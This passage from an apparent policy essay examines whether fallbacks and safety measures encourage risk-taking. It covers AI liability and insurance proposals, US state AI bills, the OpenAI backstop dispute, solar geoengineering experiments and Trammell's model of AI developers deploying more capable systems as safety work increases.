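Congress later replaced the government's share with the industry's own money. The operator of a large reactor must now carry about $500 million of private insurance for the site. If an accident costs more than that, the operators of every large reactor in the country must contribute, up to roughly $166 million per reactor. The insurance and contributions total about $16 billion. Beyond that limit the operators owe nothing, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims. In return for the cap, victims of a serious accident don't have to prove that the operator was negligent or work out which supplier was to blame.

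The cap leaves an operator with no financial reason to prevent damage above the limit. Compensation for the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan has passed ¥10 trillion, several times the American limit. The pool, however, gives each operator a reason to care how others run their plants, because a company in Ohio can owe hundreds of millions of dollars for a mistake in Georgia. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American operators founded an institute that inspects its members' plants and compares them. The pool was only part of the reason, because operators also feared new regulation and losing their business altogether.

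None of this makes a meltdown less harmful. Containment buildings and evacuation plans do that.

Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a version for AI. Developers of the most advanced models would be liable for catastrophes and near-catastrophes, whether or not they were at fault, and nobody else would be liable. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to buy insurance. Trout expects the insurers to model the risks, monitor their customers and even lobby for stricter regulation, as he argues nuclear insurers have done.

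One of his reasons is a selection problem that he calls a winner's curse. When several companies each judge whether a system is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to release it. An insurer with a more realistic estimate would charge that company a higher premium than the company thinks fair, which might make it reconsider.

Some losses are too large for any private insurer. Trout's companion paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), proposes making the government the insurer of last resort and charging every developer a fee based on the risk that developer creates. Experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate that risk in a survey. A scoring method would reward answers that turned out more common than the respondents had predicted, which is meant to make honest answers more rewarding than strategic ones. The fees would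 help fund safety research.

This scheme could work even for a disaster that left nobody to compensate, because the developer pays beforehand. In the earlier model of an actor that bears a quarter of the loss, a fee equal to the rest of the expected loss would raise its effort from 4 to the ideal 9. But the fee has to fall as the developer takes more care. A flat fee would leave effort at 4 and turn the scheme into an ordinary guarantee. The experts also have to be roughly right, because the scoring method can discourage lying but can't correct a mistake that most of them share.

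Gabriel Weil, a law professor, would rather use the courts. Because nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the courts or bankrupts the company, he proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers pay for the risk of such a catastrophe when they cause a smaller accident of the same kind.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a careless practice causes 100 accidents costing £10 million each for every catastrophe costing £100 billion. Each accident then corresponds to £1 billion in expected losses from catastrophe, so the developer would owe £1.01 billion for it. A company facing bills like that would have a strong reason to prevent catastrophes, even ones it could never pay for. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities increase, so that they could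 pay the larger bills.

The award depends entirely on the ratio of small accidents to catastrophes, which a jury would find very hard to estimate. American courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, so judges or legislators would have to change that for Weil's proposal to work. And it does nothing about a catastrophe that happens without a similar small accident first. Unlike most financial schemes, though, it still holds the developer liable after the developer has contained a failure and learned from it.

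In his 2025 article, Trout is more cautious about how much insurers will do by themselves. He accepts that insurance sometimes makes customers less careful, and argues that it helps most when companies were underestimating a catastrophic risk or could not have paid for the damage. He thinks frontier AI is such a case, but that the government would have to intervene, for example by requiring catastrophe cover and stopping developers from insuring themselves through a subsidiary. His job gives him an interest in this conclusion, but a ban on self-insurance is still a reasonable condition.

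Some insurers have been moving away from covering AI risks. In November 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that several insurers, including AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusion yet. Exclusions leave policyholders bearing more of the risk, which should make them more careful if they can pay for the harm they cause. Victims are worse off when the policyholder can't pay.

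### What California and Illinois have done

An early version of California's SB 813, from March 2025, would have allowed private bodies approved by the state's attorney general to certify companies' AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, the company would have had a complete defence against liability unless it had acted intentionally. The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected in its analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), that immunity "disincentivizes careful planning" and leaves injured people to absorb losses that others caused. The committee also noted that the bill's sponsor, an organisation named Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifying bodies.

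Such a liability shield would not necessarily remove all incentive to take care, because a developer would still have to meet the certifier's standard to get it. But precautions beyond that standard would bring no further legal protection, so the legal incentive to take care would depend on how demanding the certifiers were, and they would be competing for customers.

By May 2025, SB 813 offered certified developers weaker protection. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), describes a rebuttable presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could still win, but would have to produce evidence against the presumption.

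Neither provision is in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. Companies don't have to hire one. If someone sues a company over harm from its AI, an earlier audit that followed the agency's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

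Lawyers are not sure what that clause means. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (Mondaq) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Courts could probably have considered a careful audit without the new law, so the clause seems unlikely to shift much of the loss to others. It may persuade a few more companies to get audited.

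On 18 September, Newsom also ordered the agency to report by 16 November on further measures, including verifiers placed inside AI companies and a government-verified "kill switch" for the most advanced models. The switch is the only measure California has considered here that could make a failure less severe, if it worked.

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced a much broader liability shield in February 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms" unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly. The developer would also have to publish a safety protocol, follow it up to the model's release, and publish a report on its tests. It could skip these steps for a model it did not reasonably expect to differ much in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated.

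The bill defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. The threshold is perverse because in most areas of law, a company's liability goes up with the number of victims. Under the bill, a developer whose negligence helped someone poison 100 people could owe nothing, but it would get no protection if there were 99 victims.

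CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers debating competing proposals on AI liability in catastrophes* reports that OpenAI supported SB 3444, presenting it as a step towards a consistent safety framework across states. Anthropic opposed it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed a competing bill, SB 3261, which included independent audits and incident reports. SB 3261 would also have made developers liable for certain harms to children, according to Fortune (2026).

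Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, thought SB 3444 had little chance of passing. Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026) quotes him citing a poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. The poll question, as he describes it, was about exemption in general, not this bill's conditions. The bill had not passed by mid-June. The Senate had sent it back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

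Illinois did pass a different law, SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 7 July. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) reports that only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect in January 2027, and its requirement for independent audits takes effect a year later.

Those limits apply to fines for breaking the safety law and don't cap what a company owes people it injures. The engrossed version of the Illinois bill, which preceded the final one, gave individuals no new right to sue but left their existing legal remedies alone. The fines are small for a company that can spend more than $100 million training one model, and even smaller compared with the harm from a catastrophe, which the enacted text defines as one that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does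 more than $1 billion of damage. Most of the pressure on companies to act safely will therefore have to come from audits and ordinary lawsuits.

### The OpenAI backstop dispute

A government can also move losses from an AI company's lenders to taxpayers even when no accident has occurred. On 5 November 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a *Wall Street Journal* conference that the company was looking to banks, private equity and perhaps government to help finance its chips and data centres. She mentioned a federal "backstop", or guarantee, that would make the borrowing cheaper. Later that day she wrote that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop and that her use of the word had muddied her point.

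David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, replied that there would be no federal bailout for AI. He argued that the US had at least five major companies building frontier models, and that if one failed the others would take its place. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres, and that it should be allowed to fail if it got things wrong. But he said OpenAI had discussed loan guarantees for building chip factories in the US.

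Altman also had to explain why he had told the economist Tyler Cowen in an interview that the government would end up as AI's insurer of last resort. He said he had meant disasters, such as someone using AI for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and did not think the government should write insurance policies for AI companies. His account is an honest description of what would probably happen, but this arrangement demands less of developers than Trout's, because the government would cover the disaster and developers would pay no fee for the risk.

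A guarantee for data centres would affect the company's behaviour through its lenders, as in the bank example. Lenders who were sure of being repaid would have less reason to ask whether the company was building too much or too fast, and cheaper loans would let it build more. The guarantee would not compensate anyone harmed by an AI system.

Lenders may not believe a government that says it won't bail companies out. Hett and Schmidt found that market discipline of American financial firms weakened after the rescue of the investment bank Bear Stearns in 2008 and almost disappeared after Lehman Brothers failed. The government's decision to let Lehman fail should have made investors more careful, but the chaos that followed may have convinced them that it would never do so again. Sacks's argument about competitors is therefore a better reason to expect no bailout than his promise. A government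 can more easily refuse to rescue an AI company whose customers can quickly switch to another model than one that half the country's banks and hospitals depend on.

Researchers could test whether investors expect a rescue by watching bond prices, as Gropp and colleagues did. If the interest rate on a large AI company's debt jumped after the government credibly refused to support the company, its lenders had been expecting a rescue.

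### Which measures reduce the harm

Most measures in this area change who pays. The payment itself can reduce harm if it arrives in time, for example by covering medical treatment or keeping a harmed company's losses from spreading to its suppliers. Otherwise, a financial measure helps only by making someone more careful.

| Measure | Who bears the loss | Direct effect on harm | Likely effect on the developer |
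|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue of a failing AI company | Taxpayers | Less, if it keeps essential services running | Less care, unless the owners lose their stake |
| Nuclear-style pool with a cap | Developers up to the cap, then victims or taxpayers | None | More care below the cap, none above it |
| Government insurance with risk-based fees | Taxpayers, after developers have paid | None | More care, if the fees follow precautions |
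| Weil's larger damages | The developer and its insurer | None | More care, if the courts estimate the risk well |
| SB 3444 (not passed by June 2026) | Victims of the largest accidents | None | Less care |
| SB 813 as signed | Little change | None | Perhaps more voluntary audits |
| SB 315 | Little change | Small, if incident reports speed up the response | Somewhat more care, because of compulsory audits |
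| Guaranteed loans for data centres | Taxpayers | None | More building with less scrutiny from lenders |

The offset rate doesn't apply to the rows whose direct effect is zero. SB 3444 would have had no benefit to outweigh even a small loss of care, except whatever developers gained from being sued less. A rescue that keeps hospitals running could still do more good than harm even if it led to a fairly large loss of care.

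## Solar geoengineering: whether an untested fallback weakens support for prevention

Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere. The Royal Society's *Solar radiation modification* explains that this could mask the warming from greenhouse gases but would not address the cause, so it would be a fallback for climate change.

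Researchers measured how people responded to seat belts, naloxone and bank bailouts after these were already in use. Nobody has used solar geoengineering at scale, so if it is already weakening efforts to cut emissions, this can only be because people expect it to be available later. Many fallbacks for AI failures are also untested. Nobody has shut down the world's data centres to contain a runaway system, but a minister could start relying on such a plan today. Solar geoengineering and a global data centre shutdown would also both affect the whole world, including people who never agreed to them.

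### The worry and the opposite prediction

Cutting emissions is expensive and takes decades to show benefits, while solar geoengineering would probably be fairly cheap and fast. Critics therefore fear that governments, companies and voters will treat even research on it as a reason to cut emissions less. Climate researchers call this effect *mitigation deterrence* ("mitigation" is their word for emission cuts) or, more loosely, moral hazard.

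*Moral Hazard and Solar Geoengineering* calls the term "moral hazard" a misnomer, because the fear is that geoengineering will crowd out emissions cuts. It describes this effect as "clearly real" and predicts that vested interests will exploit it. There is also some moral hazard in the strict sense, because today's emitters would leave later generations to keep the cooling going. According to a report summarised by the University of Exeter, stopping abruptly while greenhouse gas levels were still high could warm the world by 1 to 2°C within a couple of decades.

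Many people who work on climate policy worry that solar geoengineering could weaken support for cutting emissions. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) warns of a new form of moral hazard in climate action. Climate Analytics' *Solar radiation modification* argues that even exploring the technology distracts from the urgent need to halve emissions by 2030.

News of such a drastic remedy could also have the opposite effect. Someone who learns that scientists are seriously considering dimming the sun may conclude that climate change is worse than they thought, and may support emission cuts so that nobody has to try it. *Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies*, a 2009 report by an expert group, described the relationship as too complex to say whether encouraging research would discourage emission cuts.

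### Surveys and small sums of money

Most experiments on this question give some people a short text about solar geoengineering and then compare their support for emission cuts with that of people who did not read it. *Balanced Messaging about Solar Geoengineering does not Reduce Average Support* (Antoan, Chiang and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest, a survey of 2,509 US residents. A balanced description did not change average support for policies to cut emissions, but it made people more likely to see climate change as a daunting problem that nobody can solve without cutting emissions.

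A less balanced description of solar geoengineering might weaken support for emission cuts more. SRM360's *Mitigation Displacement* (2024), an overview from a website about solar geoengineering, describes an experiment by Raimi and colleagues (2019) that tested a very negative, a neutral and a very positive description. It reports that support for emission cuts fell only among people who read that the technology was a "great solution" that left little more to do. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, report that support fell with all three descriptions, although the size and significance of the fall varied. A company selling the technology would be unlikely to describe it as cautiously as most researchers do.

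People can say they support emission cuts without giving anything up, so Merk and colleagues (2016) tested support with real money in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*. They gave German internet users €10 each to keep or spend on carbon offsets, which pay for emission cuts elsewhere, at €1 apiece. People who had read a basic text about climate change bought 4.00 offsets on average. Those who had also read about spraying particles into the atmosphere bought 4.59, and those who had instead read more about climate change bought 4.22.

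Merk and colleagues concluded that learning about the spraying made people buy more offsets, but their evidence is too weak to fully support the claim in their title. The simple differences between the groups are not statistically significant, and the increase becomes significant only after adjusting for people's other answers. The researchers collected some of those answers, such as whether people felt a moral duty to cut emissions, after people had read the text, so the text could have influenced the answers. They also analysed only 658 of the 1,262 people who finished, mainly because many had answered too fast to have read carefully.

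The evidence against a fall in purchases is better. Even people who thought the spraying would work, who had the most reason to cut back, did not buy fewer offsets. When asked, 42% of those who read about the spraying said it made them more alarmed about climate change, and 3% said less alarmed. But people who were no more alarmed than before also bought more offsets, so Merk and colleagues suspect that buyers mainly wanted to make the spraying less likely.

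Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo's own experiment was larger, with 2,284 American adults. They mixed the climate text with texts on abortion and gene editing so that participants could not easily guess the purpose and answer to please the researchers. Participants could then donate up to 30 pence they had earned in the experiment. Of those who read about solar geoengineering, 15.4% gave to a climate charity, compared with 14.3% of those who read about ordinary emission cuts and 14.8% of those who read nothing about climate. The geoengineering text also had no significant effect on clicks on a climate petition or support for a carbon tax.

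They also calculated how large an effect their data could rule out. For donations, it was a change of 5 percentage points, about a third of the share of people who gave. Support for a carbon tax could have fallen by up to about 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5. The experiment is therefore good evidence that reading one text doesn't cause a large response, but it could have missed a modest amount of crowding out.

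In *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, Merk and Wagner tested messages on about 340,000 Facebook users. They ran advertisements from a large American environmental organisation and counted how many people liked its page or signed up for its newsletter. Mentioning solar geoengineering made little difference except when the advertisements used extreme messengers and framings, such as one that called it the oil industry's latest excuse. A sample this large can reveal small effects, but a like is hard to interpret because someone who likes an advertisement for "sensible" geoengineering policy may want the technology instead of emission cuts or as well as them.

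SRM360's overview concludes that studies of the public generally find no change in support for emission cuts, and that some find an increase. It does not combine the studies into a single estimate, which would be difficult because they measure different outcomes, such as offsets in one study and likes in another.

### Games in which anyone can use the fallback

Countries would have to worry about what other countries will do with solar geoengineering, because one country could cool the whole planet. Someone who decides alone whether to buy an offset doesn't have this concern.

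In *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022) had 120 students play a game in groups of three. In each round, players had 100 units of game money and chose how much to spend on protecting their group from a disaster. After five rounds, some of the players also got access to a free technology that any group member could use to reduce the damage if the group had not spent enough. Using too much of it was also harmful, and members differed in how much they wanted.

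Players with this option spent an average of 41.0 units on prevention, while players without it spent 32.6. The group always received the highest level of the technology that any member chose, which was about 25% above the best level for the group. Players may have spent more on prevention to give overeager members less reason to use the technology. The rule change could also explain part of the difference, because spending in games like this tends to decline over time and can recover when something new happens.

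A later game, reported in *Climate cooperation with risky solar geoengineering* (Cherry, Kroll and McEvoy, 2023), varied how likely the fallback was to work. The 104 players were split into groups of four, and each group started a round with a total of 200 tokens. Each token spent on prevention protected 1% of what all the members had left, so 100 tokens removed the danger completely. If a group spent less, any member could use a free technology that would either prevent all the damage or destroy everything the group had left. Players knew the odds of each outcome when they decided how much to spend on prevention.

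| Chance that the technology works | Tokens that selfish players should spend, in theory | Tokens that groups spent | Groups that removed the danger | Players who chose the technology when they could |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No technology available | 40 to 50 | 78 | 8% | – |
| 90% | 0 | 65 | 8% | 80% |
| 50% | 0 in most cases | 93 | 36% | 15% |
| 30% | 40 to 50 | 92 | 33% | 3% |
| 10% | 40 to 50 | 95 | 39% | 7% |

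Groups spent less on prevention only when the technology was almost sure to work, and that drop, from 78 tokens to 65, was not statistically significant. With only 36 group results at those odds, a real effect could easily have gone undetected. When the technology was riskier, groups spent more on prevention than they did without the technology.

Cherry and colleagues suggest that players feared someone else would gamble with everyone's tokens. The fear was reasonable, because 15% of players chose the technology at even odds. If they decided independently, about half of all groups of four would include at least one such player.

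Spending less on prevention at the 90% odds would have made sense, because a group that spent nothing on it and used the technology would keep 180 tokens on average, compared with 100 for a group that removed the danger through prevention. Solar geoengineering would be a poorer substitute for prevention than the technology in the game, because it would leave carbon dioxide in the air and the oceans would keep getting more acidic.

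These results suggest that a fallback is more likely to weaken prevention if people find it comforting. An emergency plan to cut off electricity and networks to contain a runaway AI is frightening, so developers and voters might work harder to avoid needing it. Software that quietly reverses an AI agent's mistakes is more like the technology that works 90% of the time. The climate experiments mostly concern a fallback that people dislike, so they are weak evidence that a comforting one would not weaken prevention.

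### Expecting other people to relax

People may overestimate how much a fallback will weaken others' efforts at prevention. In an experiment described in *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (Andrews, Delton and Kline, 2022), groups tried to prevent a simulated climate disaster, with one player in each group acting as a "policymaker". The simulated geoengineering might fail but could do no harm. Kline (2022) reports in *New paper on moral hazard and geo-engineering* that the other players did not spend less on ordinary prevention when geoengineering was available, but policymakers were reluctant to use it because they expected the others to spend less.

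The leaders gave up useful protection to avoid a response that did not happen. Merk and colleagues also cite surveys and focus groups in which laypeople feared that solar geoengineering would become an excuse to keep living high-carbon lifestyles. In Merk and colleagues' own experiment, however, people who learned about solar geoengineering did not buy fewer carbon offsets.

But this is still thin evidence that people generally expect others to relax more than they would themselves. Andrews, Delton and Kline compared leaders' expectations with other players' behavior, rather than comparing each person's expectations of others with that person's own behavior. The leaders also misjudged players in a small game, whereas people outside the laboratory who expect others to relax may be thinking of oil companies, and could be right about them.

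### Governments and industries

Voters and Facebook users do not set carbon taxes or decide whether to build gas-fired power stations. Antoan and colleagues concluded that moral hazard should not discourage research on solar geoengineering as long as the public hears realistic messages about it. In an online discussion of their paper in October 2025, Olaf Corry, who studies the politics of geoengineering, called that conclusion a huge leap. He argued that elites would have more influence than the public over how the technology was used, and that most Americans already want faster emission cuts than their government delivers.

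In reply, the climate researcher Douglas MacMartin agreed that opinion surveys do not predict policy, but doubted that people would stop cutting emissions "any more than people run red lights because they have airbags". He also thought it wrong to hold back research for this reason, because that amounts to relying on the deaths of poor people to make rich people cut their emissions. Another climate researcher, Mike MacCracken, replied that solar and wind power are now so cheap that a return to coal and oil is unlikely. Corry answered that fossil fuel companies still have large investments to protect, high short-term returns and powerful lobbyists.

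Corry is right that we can infer little from the public's response about how a government or an oil company would respond. That removes a reason for reassurance, but it does not show that governments or companies would cut emissions less. SRM360 sees no clear sign so far that governments are using solar geoengineering as a reason to cut emissions less, though it expects some interest groups to promote the idea.

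Economic theory gives more reason for concern. *The Geoengineering Put* (2026) models an economy in which the carbon tax reflects the harm from extra carbon dioxide. If solar geoengineering is certain to continue once it starts, each extra tonne does less damage, so the tax falls. Companies then earn less from inventing clean energy or ways to remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they do less research on both. Under the model's baseline assumptions, geoengineering holds back research on removal until carbon dioxide reaches 706 parts per million, compared with roughly 430 today.

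The result changes if geoengineering might stop, because all the warming it had hidden would then arrive quickly. In the model, this risk can make an extra tonne of carbon dioxide more harmful than it would be without geoengineering, and the technology can then encourage research on removing carbon dioxide instead of discouraging it. As in the laboratory games, people have more reason to keep up prevention when they cannot rely on the fallback. But the model assumes that carbon taxes follow the expected damage. Many governments set them much lower or have none, and may not respond to a distant risk that geoengineering will stop.

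Two earlier climate fallbacks, adaptation and carbon dioxide removal, offer some historical evidence. In the 1990s, people worried that talking about adaptation, such as building sea walls, would undermine emission cuts. Adaptation later became an accepted part of climate policy, partly because emissions policy was progressing slowly and climate damage had begun to show. More recently, plans to remove carbon dioxide from the air have let governments keep the same long-term goals while making smaller cuts now. SRM360 notes that opponents of strict emission cuts have promoted both fallbacks as alternatives. It also says that it is hard to tell whether emissions would have fallen faster without them, because no comparison case exists.

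Experts disagree about how solar geoengineering would affect emission cuts. In its November 2025 *Emissions survey*, SRM360 asked 29 of them how much it would delay cuts, on a scale that also let them answer that it would speed cuts up. SRM360's *Navigating Plan C* describes a range of views in such informal surveys on whether it would slow or accelerate the move away from fossil fuels. The answers document the disagreement, but a sample of 29 people who work on the subject can't settle it.

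### How an experiment on AI could work

None of these experiments covered AI. Researchers could adapt them by describing a plan for containing a runaway system, then asking participants how strictly governments should regulate developers, how soon a company should release its next model, and which tasks they would trust that model with. Another group should read about the danger without the plan, because alarm at the thought of runaway AI could otherwise hide any relaxation the plan caused.

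The experiment should also vary how likely the plan is to work, since players in the 2023 game behaved differently when the fallback was nearly certain to work. The most useful participants would be company managers and government officials, because they control how much prevention happens. They are hard to recruit in large numbers, and their survey answers may be more cautious than their decisions when a competitor is about to release a better model.

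## Developers who deploy more capable systems because they feel safer

Company managers are hard to recruit for experiments, so most of what researchers know about how AI developers would respond to extra safety comes from theory. The simplest model, in *Notes on risk compensation* by the economist Philip Trammell, covers measures that make AI less likely to fail, but a small change extends it to fallbacks.

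### A developer with no rivals

Trammell imagines one AI company that chooses C, its capability level. People outside the company have already done an amount S of safety work. Once deployed, the system either causes an existential catastrophe immediately or turns out to be safe. The probability that everyone survives is

exp(−C/S)

This equals 1 when C is zero and falls towards 0 as C grows. More safety work makes any given system safer, and doubling it would let the company deploy twice the capability at the same risk.

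Trammell measures capability by how much good it does the company, so each extra unit of C is worth one unit of utility. The catastrophe counts as zero, and k is how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe. The company gets C + k if the system is safe and nothing if it isn't, so it chooses C to maximise

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Raising C slightly increases the payoff from surviving by a proportion 1/(C + k) and reduces the chance of surviving by a proportion 1/S. The company keeps going until the two are equal, which happens when C + k = S. It therefore chooses

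C = S − k

or deploys nothing risky if k is larger than S. Putting this choice back into the first formula gives a survival probability of exp(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is zero, the chance of survival is about 37% however much safety work anyone does, because the company offsets all of it by deploying more capable systems. If k is positive, which Trammell thinks is the more typical case, safety work lowers the chance of survival. With k at 4, raising safety work (S) from 5 to 10 leads the company to raise capability (C) from 1 to 6, and the chance of survival falls from 82% to 55%.

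This happens because the company has ordinary life to protect. When S is just above k, the company can gain little from AI compared with the value of ordinary life, so it barely uses AI. As S grows, the possible gains become so large that ordinary life hardly affects the company's decision, and it accepts nearly as much risk as a company with nothing to lose.

Trammell compares safety work to a better way of growing carrots. The better method makes carrots cheaper, so a shopper who sees carrots and potatoes as substitutes will buy more carrots and fewer potatoes. Similarly, safety work lets developers gain capability at less risk, so a developer who sees capability and survival as substitutes will choose more capability and accept a lower chance of survival.

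The result does not require an exponential. In another example, Trammell uses 1 − C²/S instead. When k is zero, the company again chooses C so that the probability of survival is the same for every S, in this case two thirds.

The order of events matters more. If the company had to choose C before outsiders added safety work, the extra work would simply make everyone safer. In practice, people respond to each other after a delay, so safety work can help for a while even if the company later cancels the benefit. Trammell also assumes that the company does no safety work of its own that it could cut, which rules out crowding out.

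### When extra capability stops being useful

In the model so far, the company can always gain more by deploying something more capable. Trammell thinks this is unrealistic because, at any given time, adding capability beyond some level would cost more than it brought in, even if it were perfectly safe. The next table sets k at 4 and compares a company with no such limit to one that gains nothing from raising C above 5.

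| Safety work S | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 5 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 5 | 1 | 82% | 1 | 82% |
| 9 | 5 | 57% | 5 | 57% |
| 20 | 16 | 45% | 5 | 78% |
| 50 | 46 | 40% | 5 | 90% |

Once the second company reaches its limit, extra safety only makes it safer. Survival therefore falls at first and then recovers.

Trammell sees the same pattern in the history of aviation. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes. Early safety improvements probably increased the number of accidents by making flying worthwhile. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because even the most reckless flying would save passengers only a few minutes and perhaps a little money.

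Going slightly faster can decide a NASCAR race, so a driver who holds back for safety gives up a lot and will use a safer car to get some of it back. This would explain why researchers found clearer signs of compensation in racing than on ordinary roads. The amount of compensation depends on how much danger makes people hold back from what they would otherwise do.

The sharp limit in the table is a simplification. Trammell expects that making planes 1% safer would still lead to slightly more carelessness or flying, but much less than 1% more.

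### What a fallback changes

Trammell does not apply his model to measures that reduce severity, but it is easy to extend to them. A fallback makes the catastrophe less bad, so it narrows the gap between the catastrophe and life without AI, which lowers k and does not change S. Since the company chooses C = S − k, it raises C by exactly as much as k falls.

The next table sets S at 10. The expected loss is the probability of failure multiplied by k.

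| k | C | Probability of failure | Expected loss | Expected loss if C had not changed | Offset rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 → 2 | 6 → 8 | 45% → 55% | 1.80 → 1.10 | 0.90 | 0.22 |
| 9 → 7 | 1 → 3 | 10% → 26% | 0.86 → 1.81 | 0.67 | 6.0 |
| 12 → 8 | 0 → 2 | 0% → 18% | 0 → 1.45 | 0 | – |

In the first row, the company was already taking a large risk. Halving the severity makes it somewhat bolder, but most of the benefit remains. In the second row, the company was holding back almost completely because it had so much to lose. The fallback reduces severity by only 22%, which by the break-even rule could offset a 29% rise in the probability of failure, but the probability nearly triples. In the last row, the company would not have deployed anything risky without the fallback, so the fallback creates an expected loss where there was none.

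To find where the effect changes sign, write the expected loss as

k × [1 − exp(−(1 − k/S))]

The expected loss rises as k increases from zero, reaches a peak, and then falls back to zero when k equals S. The peak is where (1 + k/S) × exp(k/S − 1) = 1, which makes k/S about 0.56. A slightly better fallback reduces the expected loss when k/S is below that ratio and increases it when k/S is above. Above the peak, only a very large improvement reduces the expected loss. If k is 9 without a fallback, for example, the fallback would have to bring k below about 1.5 to reduce the expected loss.

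As in the earlier model of prevention spending, the company is better off in every row. But suppose the catastrophe also causes other people a loss of 90, which the company ignores. If the fallback lowers only the company's k, from 9 to 7, the other people's expected loss rises from 8.6 to 23.3. If the fallback protects only the other people, the company's k stays at 9, its behaviour doesn't change, and the others get the full predicted benefit. The earlier model gave the same result, which makes it more believable that it matters who the fallback protects.

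These results depend most on the assumption that capability has no upper limit. If the company gains nothing from a C above 3, then with S at 10 it chooses 3 whether k is 4 or 2. The fallback then halves the expected loss from 1.04 to 0.52, and the offset rate is zero.

The calculation also assumes that the fallback works equally well for every system. A plan to isolate a runaway AI might work on a weak system and fail on a strong one. If so, a company that raised C would weaken its own protection. The calculation further assumes that the company knows how good the fallback is. If the company believes k has fallen from 4 to 2 when it is still 4, it raises C to 8 and the expected loss rises from 1.80 to 2.20.

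Finally, under the exponential formula, risk starts rising as soon as C is above zero, and the model treats a catastrophe as one event of fixed size. The figure of 0.56 is specific to this formula and is not an estimate for any real company. More generally, a fallback is most likely to backfire when fear of the catastrophe was the main reason the company was cautious.

### Whether developers are holding back at all

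The main objection to Trammell's argument comes from a commenter on his post, who worried that casual readers would assume the effect obviously applies to AI. The commenter said it requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that developers are holding back a lot from what they could achieve if they weren't worried about safety. The commenter didn't think this was happening and thought it might never happen, because the world could keep developing AI at nearly full speed until AI either succeeded or killed everyone. In that case, safety work would be straightforwardly good because there would be no restraint for it to weaken.

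The commenter did think one bad scenario was realistic, in which everyone becomes cautious later on, but less cautious than if nobody had worked out how to build AI more safely. Even then, the biggest danger might come from whichever developer most underestimated the risk, and a lot of technical safety work helps people agree on how large the risk is. If so, that work would be useful in the situation where risk compensation was strongest.

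Trammell largely accepted this. He edited his introduction to say that he didn't know whether compensation mattered much for AI. He agreed that there wasn't much restraint at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change. Developers might one day be able to build systems that offered something close to utopia if they worked and carried large risks if they didn't. Like the racing driver, a company in that position would be holding back from a great deal. He also welcomed the suggestion that safety work might mostly be informing people about danger, and said that worries about compensation were then a reason to keep it that way.

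The objection also applies to fallbacks, because a developer that already deploys the most capable system it can build has no spare capability to release when failure becomes less severe. Fallbacks would then be safest to introduce around the least cautious companies. But the commenter was describing conditions before AI companies paused training and shelved a release over safety in 2026. The objection is less convincing now that at least some companies have shown restraint.

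A better emergency plan might lead a company to deploy sooner if fear of a disaster is holding it back, but not if it is waiting because it is short of chips.

Another commenter argued that people running AI companies and people working on safety want much the same things and mainly disagree about how dangerous AI is. Trammell wasn't persuaded that their goals were so similar, but he agreed that the disagreement about danger could be the bigger factor. That disagreement wouldn't necessarily change his result. A company that always believes twice as much safety work has been done as really has will choose C = 2S − k. It takes more risk than it realises, but extra safety work still leads it to choose a higher C. The result changes more if the company misjudges how much *additional* safety work achieves.

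### The dangerous valley

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes a related problem that can arise even when a developer decides only whether to deploy a system, not exactly how capable to make it.

If the system is badly aligned, even a selfish developer won't deploy it, because the developer would suffer in the resulting catastrophe. If the system is very well aligned, the developer deploys it and society is mostly safe. A "dangerous valley" lies between these cases, where the system is safe enough for deployment to benefit the developer but not safe enough for it to benefit society. Improving alignment only partway can therefore leave people in more danger than not improving it at all.

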